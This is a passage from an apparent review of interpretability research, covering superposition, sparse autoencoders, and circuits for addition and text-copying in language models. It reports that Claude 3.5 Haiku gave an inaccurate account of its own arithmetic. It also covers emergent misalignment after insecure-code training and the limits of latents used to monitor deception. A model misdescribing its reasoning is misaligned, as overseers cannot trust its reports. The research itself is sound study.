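If the codewords identify the inputs, moving a pattern of activity from one codeword to another should change the answer. The researchers moved the activations that one input produced onto the neurons of another input with a codeword of the same length. For every pair they tested, the strongest output was then the one for the second input.

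They also rebuilt the network from their explanation. They kept the trained codewords but replaced all the weights with a rule with three numbers: one weight for neurons inside a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the readout. This raised the loss by only 13 per cent. New five-neuron codewords, which they designed to overlap as little as possible, did about as well. Five-neuron codewords that were not designed this way raised the loss by 67 to 90 per cent, so keeping overlaps small matters more than which neurons belong to which codeword.

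The researchers have not explained the last 12 or 13 per cent. Weights within a codeword vary, and neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. But when the researchers fitted individual weights to a designed code in which every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords, the weights varied almost as much.

Training has now produced codes similar to the random ones that Hänni and colleagues proposed in 2024 for computing logical ANDs. But the trained network had a different task and only one layer, so nobody knows whether such codes still work when one layer's errors pass into the next.

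The choice of loss also limits what the result can explain. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, networks trained on squared error stored features in shared dimensions, but in another toy model the same loss did not lead neurons to share the computation of ReLU functions. Language models usually learn to predict the next word using a loss based on the probability they give to the correct word. Neither toy model used this loss.

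## Evidence from language models: how far the superposition picture carries over

People who apply the toy picture to language models may be claiming that superposition occurs in these models, that it explains something the models do, or that researchers can recover the overlapping features. Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others. For example, a network could store its features in superposition even if no method could find them. Finding useful directions in a network also doesn't show that it uses superposition, because a method could find such directions even if the features didn't overlap at all.

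### More features than dimensions

Superposition is easiest to establish at a language model's output. The model's last matrix has a row of weights for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. The network scores each possible next token by multiplying the final activations by that token's row. There are typically more than fifty thousand rows and at most a few thousand dimensions, so the rows cannot all be at right angles. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, checked four families of language models and found that no row had shrunk to zero. The networks therefore represent every token, in overlapping directions.

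The middle layers are harder to judge because nobody has a list of their features to count. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the Pythia networks that responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three neurons identified it almost perfectly. Gurnee's team took this as a sign of superposition but, as Shi and colleagues point out, did not try to show that the network had more features than neurons. A neuron could also respond to unrelated phrases without superposition, if the features are at right angles to one another but their directions don't line up with single neurons.

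### Width and loss

A language model's loss falls smoothly as a power of the network's size. To see whether superposition could be the reason, Liu and colleagues changed the toy model of Elhage and colleagues so that some of its 10,240 features were much more common than others. They also controlled how much superposition the network had by adding a term to the training rule that either shrank the feature vectors or pushed them towards length 1.

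With weak superposition, the toy network stored only the most common features, and nearly all its loss came from the ones it left out. How fast the loss fell with width depended on how steeply frequency dropped from the common features to the rare ones. With strong superposition, the network stored every feature, and the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the width. The fitted exponents for three very different frequency distributions were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89.

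The reason is geometrical. If only feature *j* is present, the reading for feature *i* should be zero, but it roughly equals the overlap between the two features' directions, so the squared error is roughly the overlap squared. In a space with *m* dimensions, the squares of a unit vector's overlaps with *m* perpendicular axes add up to 1, so if the feature directions are spread evenly, their average squared overlap is 1/*m*. With 1,000 dimensions the typical overlap is about 0.03, and doubling the number of dimensions halves the squared error.

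This argument fails if a few features are far more common than the rest. Suppose the frequency of the *i*th most common feature falls as 1/*i*^α. When α is above about 1.5, the toy model's loss falls faster than 1/*m*. For tokens in ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the 1/*m* rule should apply to them.

Liu and colleagues tested it on the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, which range from about 100 million weights to about 70 billion. They measured each network's loss on four collections of text and fitted

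*L* = *C*/*m*^*a* + *L*₀

where *L*₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on size, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The fitted exponent *a* was 0.91 ± 0.04. At that value, doubling the width cuts the first term by 47 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the theory. From published results on another family, Chinchilla, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

Few toy models of neural networks predict a number this close to a measurement on real ones. But the fit has 18 adjustable numbers, and the exponent depends on 16 of them. These are the values of *L*₀, the part of the loss that the fit treats as constant, with one value for each combination of model family and text.

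The comparison also equates features with tokens and covers only the output matrix, not the intermediate layers that process the text's meaning. The average squared overlap between the matrix's rows shrank roughly as 1/*m*, but the data were too noisy for Liu and colleagues to fit a line. Wider networks in these families usually have more layers too, and some of the improvement must come from the added depth. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss from limited depth probably falls at a similar rate, but they have no formula for it. They expect depth to matter more in models above 70 billion weights, which designers have mostly enlarged by adding layers.

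Mechanisms other than superposition can also produce an exponent near 1, so the exponent alone does not identify the cause. In an earlier toy model, many parameters do the same noisy job and their errors average out, which also gives a loss proportional to 1/*m*. Liu and colleagues think that model applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. Physicists have the same difficulty identifying a material from its critical exponent. A stronger test would change the overlaps in a language model while keeping its width fixed, as the researchers did in the toy model, and see whether the loss changes as predicted.

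### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. For instance, a network may classify an altered photograph of a truck as a car, even though it still looks like a truck to a person. Researchers have offered several explanations for these errors, and superposition is one of the newer ones.

Elhage and colleagues found that their toy network became easier to attack as it packed more features into each dimension. With attacks limited to a tenth of the average input's size, the network's vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. They hesitated to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice, since other good explanations don't involve superposition.

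Overlap helps an attacker because many tiny errors can add up. Suppose 400 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Ordinary inputs contain only a few of them, so the interference is small. An attacker can nudge all 400 by 0.01, each in the direction that raises the target's reading. Together they raise it by 400 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.4. The combined nudge has a length of only 0.2, and a nudge of that length to the target feature alone would raise the reading by half as much.

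In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this mechanism on an artificial task. A small network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it through a narrow layer, and has to pick the class with the most evidence. Because the researchers defined the right answer, they could check that an attack had not changed it. They also calculated the most effective attack from the directions of the classes. A standard search method found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

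Their other experiments agreed with the theory. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When they forced a single class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between other classes did not affect its inputs. When the inputs were independent, attacks designed for one network fooled a second only 5 per cent of the time, because each network had arranged its features differently. Strong correlations among the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and the figure rose to 98 per cent.

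This is good evidence that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but it does not show that ordinary image classifiers are vulnerable for that reason. Stevinson and colleagues trained image networks to sort pictures into ten classes, with a narrow layer before the output. They measured how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target, and compared these changes with the overlap between class directions. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with 59 per cent accuracy compared with 89 per cent for the ten-dimensional one.

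Shi and colleagues report that these networks' resistance to attack stayed low and roughly flat as the last layer widened. If overlap between classes were the main weakness, widening the layer should have protected them. Class overlap therefore seems to shape the attacks when the last layer is very narrow, but something else must make the wider networks vulnerable. It could be overlap between features in earlier layers, which nobody measured directly.

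Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, they found that training a network to resist attacks reduced its superposition. They report the same for the image classifier ResNet18, where they had to measure superposition indirectly, by how accurately a sparse autoencoder could reproduce the activations. Leonard Bereska and colleagues instead estimated how many features a network uses, and found that this number can rise as the network becomes more robust. Both measures depend on sparse autoencoders, so the disagreement may be due more to the autoencoders than to the networks.

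### How a sparse autoencoder works

The toy picture suggests a way to decompose a language model's activations. If each activation is a sum of a few feature directions from a long list, a second network might be able to learn the list.

Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations *h* at one layer. The sparse autoencoder turns each *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, whose entries are called latents, and then tries to rebuild *h* from them:

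*z* = ReLU(*Uh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Each column of *D* is a direction that may correspond to a feature, and the matching entry of *z* is how strongly that direction is present. Training reduces the squared difference between *h* and *ĥ* plus a penalty on the total activity in *z*. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on each input. If one latent's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and represents French text, the activation (6, 8) is 10 times that direction, so that latent can be 10 and every other latent can stay at zero.

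The researchers then describe each latent based on the texts that activate it most, as others had done with BERT's neurons. They can test the description by fixing the latent at a high value while the language model runs and checking whether the output changes to match.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million ever became active. Some latents seemed to stand for flattery, deception and bugs in computer code, and fixing some of these at high values changed the network's answers in the expected way. The researchers selected successful examples, however, and adjusted the strength of each change by hand. Another group trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Researchers chose the number of latents in each autoencoder, so these totals don't show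 how many features the networks have.

### Scores that survive without much training

Researchers can test whether autoencoders recover the right directions only if they already know those directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents. Two popular designs reproduced about 67 per cent of the variance but found only three of the directions. Another design found almost all of them. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in language, the designs recovered between 7 and 43 per cent of the directions.

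The same researchers also tried autoencoders on real language models with much of the learning switched off. In some, they froze the directions in *D* at random values. In others, they froze the part that computes *z*, or let the directions move only slightly from their random starting points. Shi and colleagues summarise the scores:

| Test | Fully trained | Frozen or barely trained |
|---|---|---|
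| Predicting when a latent is active from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing a particular answer by editing latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Random directions also looked meaningful to the people who read BERT's top sentences, so the first row is less surprising. The last row is more troubling because researchers often treat successful editing as the best evidence that a latent is real.

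Learning still matters, though. When the test allowed five latents per concept, fully trained autoencoders did 3 to 8 per cent better than partly frozen ones, whose unfrozen parts still learned from the data. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues tested autoencoders on a task in which GPT-2 has to choose between names such as Mary and John. They found that an autoencoder with frozen directions gave much worse control over the answer than a trained one. A more specific test can therefore distinguish real learning from chance, even where the three tests in the table hardly do.

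Accurate reconstruction can also mislead because activations may vary a lot along a direction without affecting the output. Dan Braun and colleagues found an autoencoder with 593 latents near one such direction. When they trained another to preserve the network's output as well as its later activations, it had two latents in that region.

### Absorbed latents and changing seeds

The penalty on activity can leave a latent inactive on some inputs that fit its meaning. David Chanin and colleagues studied how Gemma 2, a Google language model, represents the first letter of a word. Suppose one latent stands for "begins with S" and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", for a total of two units of activity. The autoencoder can reduce this to one unit by adding the S direction to the "short" latent and silencing the S latent on that word. It still rebuilds the activation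 just as accurately, and the penalty is lower, so training favours this arrangement, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption.

They found a latent in Gemma 2 that detected words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on "short". When they removed the latent for "short", the correct letter's lead over the others fell by more than 6 logits, while removing any other latent changed the lead by less than 0.5. A researcher who had read only the S latent's top examples would have had no reason to expect it to miss "short". An engineer who used such a latent to monitor for deception would have the same problem, since it might not activate on the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

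A newer design, called Matryoshka after the nested Russian dolls, makes the first few latents reconstruct the activation by themselves, so more specialised latents cannot substitute for them. On the first-letter task, it reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained two percentage points less of the variance.

In the example, the penalty causes absorption even if the directions for S and "short" are perpendicular, so absorption is not evidence against superposition.

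Latents can also depend on the random seed used to start training. Patrick Leask and colleagues trained two small autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds and found that 94 per cent of the latents in the first had a reasonably close match in the second. Other training objectives gave different latents each time. This may matter less than it seems. In a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, the latents that reappeared carried most of the useful information, and the others tended to fall within the same small subspaces in every run. These unstable latents may be like axes drawn at different angles on the same map, which can describe the same positions. If so, the subspace is a property of the network, but a description of one unstable latent may not apply to the next run.

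### Circles and curves

A sparse autoencoder treats every feature as a single direction with a strength, but some things that a network represents don't fit this description. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months as circles, each in a two-dimensional part of the activation space. A circle suits the calendar because it puts Sunday next to Monday. If the seven days are evenly spaced, moving two days forward is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day.

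To test whether the circles affect the models' answers, the researchers replaced only the position on the circle with its value from another question. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer's activations. GPT-2 also has clean circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so a circle can be present in a network that is bad at the task the circle seems suited to. The researchers did not test whether GPT-2 uses its circles.

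Even a circle that the language model uses may not be a basic feature. In 2026 Lucas Prieto and colleagues showed that a toy network can produce a similar circle by compressing twelve ordinary features, one for each month, if neighbouring months tend to occur together. Both accounts fit the pictures of the circle, so it is still unclear whether the language model has one circular feature or twelve ordinary ones.

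Either way, curved shapes make an autoencoder's latents harder to interpret. Usha Bhalla and colleagues tried five autoencoder designs on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the autoencoders covered a curve with many latents, each active on a short stretch, instead of a few that span it. Among the latents for calendar years, some were active for a particular decade and others for a particular final digit. Someone who correctly describes one of these latents may not notice that it covers part of a curve. To find the whole shape, researchers have to work out which latents belong together, for instance from how often they are active at the same time.

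### Practical tasks

Engineers might accept an imperfect list of features if it helped them monitor or control a network, but several studies in 2025 found that autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at these tasks. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 bring 500 concepts into its answers without making the answers worse. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and using an autoencoder latent scored 0.165. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues looked at situations in which autoencoders should help to detect a concept, such as when data is scarce or mislabelled, and found that ordinary logistic regression did better on average in every one.

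Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similarly disappointing result in March 2025. When it tried to detect harmful requests, simple probes on the raw activations worked better on new kinds of request than probes on sparse autoencoder latents. The team then lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders.

The poor results may be partly due to how people choose latents. Wu and colleagues relied on automatic labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled examples to choose latents, steering performed nearly as well as a standard form of fine-tuning, though still worse than prompting. Defenders can also object that these comparisons name the concept in advance, which removes the main reason for using an autoencoder. An autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do, but Shi and colleagues found no measurement of how useful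 this is.

In the most convincing practical success, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two professions apart using biographies in which gender always matched profession, so it learned to rely on gender. They traced its decision in a small Pythia network to 67 latents, and a person read descriptions of these and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the group it classified least accurately rose from 24 to 76 per cent, while removing 55 random latents made no difference. In Gemma 2 it rose from 18 to 50 per cent, but a simpler classifier that used hand-chosen keywords reached 87. The person also knew what kind of cue to look for, which would not be the case with an unknown flaw.

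An experiment from May 2026 suggests that a latent's description is a poor guide to its effects. A language model had to pick which of several similar latents would steer a prompt in a given way. A perfect ranking would score 0, and guessing would score about 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each latent most. Information about which later latents each one affects improved the score to 0.381, which is still closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking.

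Minegishi and colleagues (2026) use overlaps between features to explain emergent misalignment, the general misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. They propose that strengthening one feature also strengthens others whose directions overlap with it, including harmful ones. They took a training set of secure and insecure code and removed the half that lay closest to toxic features in Gemma 2. The number of misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, a larger drop than after removing the same number of examples at random. This supports the proposal, since the geometry predicted which examples would do harm. But most of the misaligned answers remained, and using a language model to choose which examples to remove worked about as well.

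## Evidence from language models: addition and text-copying, from small networks to large ones

Superposition concerns how networks store information. Researchers have also reverse-engineered small networks to learn how they compute, then looked for the same algorithms in language models. Two of the best-studied tasks are adding numbers and copying text.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps round, as hours do on a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers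 call grokking.

The trained network represents each number *a* as a point on a circle with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. The attention heads and the MLP combine the points for *a* and *b*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

This adds the two angles. The last step gives each possible answer *c* the score

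cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

On a clock with 12 numbers, each step is 30°. The number 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The first formula gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the coordinates of the point at 60°, which is the number 2. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8 scores −1.

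With 113 numbers, neighbours on a single circle get almost the same score. If *k* is 1, the right answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues had strong evidence for this account. The formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. They also used the account to follow the training, and found that the circles developed gradually, well before the jump in accuracy. The jump came as a penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised.

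### The clock and the pizza

Researchers now call this method the clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked in *The Clock and the Pizza* whether similar networks always learn it. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention held constant. Both placed the numbers on circles, but only the network with ordinary attention used the clock.

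The second network took the midpoint of the two numbers' points. On the 12-number clock, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 modulo 12 has its midpoint on the straight line from 1 to 7, so the network can get the sum by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza, which gives the method its name. The clock method has to multiply coordinates, which attention can do, while the pizza method needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily.

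The pizza fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 0. The pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which is 0.87 for 8 and 6 but zero for 10 and 4. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the network only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent.

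They could tell the methods apart because the pizza network's scores depended on the difference between the two numbers. For each of its three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75. Someone who knew only the clock formula might have taken 75 per cent as fairly good support for the wrong explanation.

The attention setting was the only planned difference between these networks. When Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength and network width, the networks switched abruptly between the methods. Some ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others didn't use circles at all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that one-layer networks without attention used every available frequency, which would be 56 for addition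 modulo 113, while transformers used far fewer.

That paper proposes a more abstract algorithm that the different networks share. The proposal may well be right, but a description that covers more networks gives less detail about how any one of them works. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how training produces the circles in a two-layer network, and attributes them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights happen to favour some frequencies over others.

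### Helices and heuristics

Language models have to add ordinary numbers, which don't wrap round. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the clock in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each network all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98 per cent.

They found that these networks represent a number roughly as a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a point. To add 36 and 59 on that circle, a network would add 216° and 324° to get 540°. That is one full turn plus 180°, the point for numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 342°, the point for 95.

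To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and then inserted activations for the right one. Inserting the real activations raised the right answer's score by up to 8.34 logits. Activations rebuilt from the helix, which has nine components, raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions in which the activations vary most and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. The helix therefore captures most of what the network uses for addition. The helix worked less well when the task was to multiply by 1.5, so the activations probably contain other information about numbers.

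In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 carry the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the networks use the clock. But they couldn't isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines, and they say they don't know exactly how the network builds the helix for the sum. The clock and the pizza both begin with numbers on circles and differ in this step, so the evidence for a circular representation is much better than the evidence for the clock itself.

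Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 networks, and described them differently. In their account, the networks add with a "bag of heuristics", simple rules that single neurons carry out. On 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron raises the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the network's answer.

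About 200 neurons in each middle or late layer, or 1.5 per cent of the layer, were enough for Llama 3 8B to do arithmetic well. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91 per cent of these important neurons to a simple pattern. When they removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums that type should help with fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points, a larger drop than on other sums. This is good evidence that the patterns describe at least part of what the neurons do. But the researchers chose the patterns themselves after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that networks may divide the work in ways people would not think of.

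They also followed Pythia through training, from the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic. The heuristics emerged steadily, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. Nanda and colleagues' one-layer network, by contrast, memorised its training examples before it could add new pairs.

The two accounts of language models conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a rule, and because its activity repeats every ten numbers, we can also describe it with waves. As with the small exclusive-or network, more than one explanation may fit the same weights. The researchers disagree mainly about whether all these parts carry out a single procedure.

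### Tracing 36 + 59

In the same year, a team at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which is to study a simplified replacement for the network.

They trained a second network to imitate Haiku's MLPs. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to produce the MLPs' outputs instead of reconstructing an activation. The largest version has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on each token. Each feature takes its input from the activations at one layer and can contribute to the imitated outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The researchers copy the attention patterns from the original network without explaining them, and add error terms for everything the imitation gets wrong on the prompt. This lets them calculate how much each active feature adds to another and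 draw a graph from the prompt to the answer. They then remove the less important parts of the graph, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and about 80 per cent of the behaviour explained.

For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. In one, which estimated the size of the result, a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, which dealt with the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths favour 95.

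The team checked these paths by changing the corresponding activations in Haiku. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the answer changed to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became what 9 + 9 would give. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The experiment still supports the claim that the two paths are largely separate.

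They can also explain why the network needs a feature for "6 plus 9" before it has one for "ends in 5". A feature becomes active when its inputs add up to more than some threshold. A single feature that recognised every sum of 5 directly from the two numbers would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so at least one of them would also pass the threshold. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, much like a memorised table of one-digit sums.

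Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the "6 plus 9" feature was also active outside arithmetic problems. In one example, the model had to predict the year, 1995, in a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. When they replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This makes it much less likely that the feature was an accident of one prompt.

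They also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as taught in schools. The trace showed the same two paths as before, so this description was wrong.

Ameisen and colleagues think their features broadly agree with both earlier accounts. Many are simple rules like those of Nikankin and colleagues, and the last-digit path resembles the circle with period 10. Other features, such as one for sums that begin with 95, do not fit a description in terms of waves. Studying the one-layer networks would not have led researchers to expect the path that estimates size, because numbers modulo 113 go round in a circle and have no overall size.

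### How well the replacement matches

The replacement is a model of Haiku in the ordinary scientific sense. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the network's mechanisms.

For a smaller language model with 18 layers, a replacement without error terms predicted the same next token as the original half the time. The test prompts were fairly demanding, ones where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80 per cent confidence. For Haiku, the approximation of the MLPs had an error of about 22 per cent.

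With the error terms added, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt under study. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the two take the same steps. A better test is to disturb both and compare the effects. One layer after the disturbance, the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

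A feature that writes to many layers can also hide steps. On a prompt about capitals, a replacement with separate features for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer, but the version with cross-layer features did not. If these features also strengthen each other in the original network, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism, though it is easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses to test by changing the original network.

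### Heads that copy text

If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt", a language model will probably continue with "Sally". Researchers at Anthropic worked out in 2021 how a network with two layers of attention and no MLPs does this. At each position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token, so the position of "Sally" receives the information that "Aunt" came just before it. At the final "Aunt", a head in the second layer, called an induction head, attends to the position with that information and copies "Sally". The induction head depends on the first head's output, so this method needs two layers.

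In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported induction heads in networks of many sizes. They suggested that these heads are the main source of in-context learning, a network's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions, for instance by picking up a task from a few examples. They had strong causal evidence for this in small networks without MLPs, but in large ones their evidence was mostly that the heads formed at the stage of training when in-context learning suddenly improved.

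Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in 2025 by ablating heads in a range of language models. Learning from examples depended less on induction heads than on another kind of head, especially in the larger networks. These other heads carry a summary of the task, such as "give the opposite", and many had begun as induction heads earlier in training. So the mechanism from the two-layer network does occur in large ones, but the broader claim about what it explains now looks too strong. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure in-context learning. Olsson's team mainly compared how well a network predicts tokens early and late in a text, rather than testing how well it learns a task from examples.

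The tracing method used on Haiku does not help explain induction. On the Aunt Sally prompt, its graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction. The graph does not explain why the head attends to "Sally", which is the important part, because the method copies the head's attention pattern from the original network. Ameisen and colleagues concede that earlier work on the two-layer network explained this case better.

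### What it means for two networks to share a mechanism

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one network applies to another. Even identifying the same part in two networks is difficult because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the third head in a layer of one network may do the job that the seventh does in another. Trott proposes five ways in which parts of two networks can correspond, and uses induction heads as an example of a part that seems to generalize well across networks.

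| Axis | What the two networks share | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A part that does the same job | They appear in networks of various sizes |
| Developmental | The part appears at a similar point in training | They develop along similar paths |
| Positional | The part is at a similar depth | They tend to be at similar relative depths |
| Relational | The part works with others in the same way | They depend on a head that looks back one token |
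| Configurational | The part has a similar place or shape among the weights or activations | None given |

Trott tested two of these axes on heads that attend to the previous token. The test used four Pythia networks, ranging from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine copies of each that had different random starting weights. Trott measured the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token.

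Such heads typically emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, whatever the size of the network. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95 per cent of the variation in the strongest head's score. The larger networks developed these heads somewhat earlier, and the heads' scores rose faster and further. The heads' positions varied more than their timing, especially between networks of different sizes. All the networks had the same training data, and even the largest is small by current standards. Trott also points out that the scores measure where a head attends, which is not enough to establish what it does.

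On the configurational axis, the one-layer networks and the language models match in that both represent numbers on circles, but the circles differ. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies with no obvious meaning, while the periods in language models fit the decimal system. The networks and language models do not match well in development, and the evidence on function is incomplete because nobody has isolated the central step in a language model. Some language models must also need extra steps. Gemma 2 9B, for example, reads numbers one digit at a time, and Kantamneni and Tegmark note that it has to put the digits together somehow.

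### Should researchers begin with small networks?

Neel Nanda, who led the study of addition modulo 113, has warned against building theories on toy networks without checking them on real ones. The research on addition supports his warning. A researcher who had studied only the clock network would have been wrong about a nearly identical one, and studying both would not have shown how Haiku estimates the size of a sum.

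*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) studies modular addition with several inputs. It argues that a thorough theoretical understanding of a simple set-up is a valuable starting point, but concedes that it is still hard to explain how language models do modular addition. Small networks have already supplied useful hypotheses about larger ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the clock algorithm from Nanda and colleagues, and Olsson's team knew what an induction head looks like because others had found one in a two-layer model.

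Researchers who look for a particular mechanism risk stopping when they find signs of it. Lindsey and colleagues prefer to explore a large network with as few assumptions as possible. They say many of their findings surprised them, though they had not written down their expectations beforehand. Their approach also misses things, as the Aunt Sally prompt shows, so it can't replace work on small networks.

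Experiments on a large network can settle whether it uses a particular part on a particular input. If swapping one feature changes the output from 1995 to 1998, that is convincing evidence that the feature matters for that input. Showing that nothing else contributes is much harder, because the tracing method misses so much. Lindsey and colleagues say that searching for a dangerous mechanism with their method and finding none would be only modest evidence that the network is safe.

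Studying one finished network also can't show which training conditions produced its mechanism. Zhong and colleagues could investigate this for the clock and pizza mechanisms by training their small networks many times with different settings. Training a commercial language model that many times would be far too expensive.
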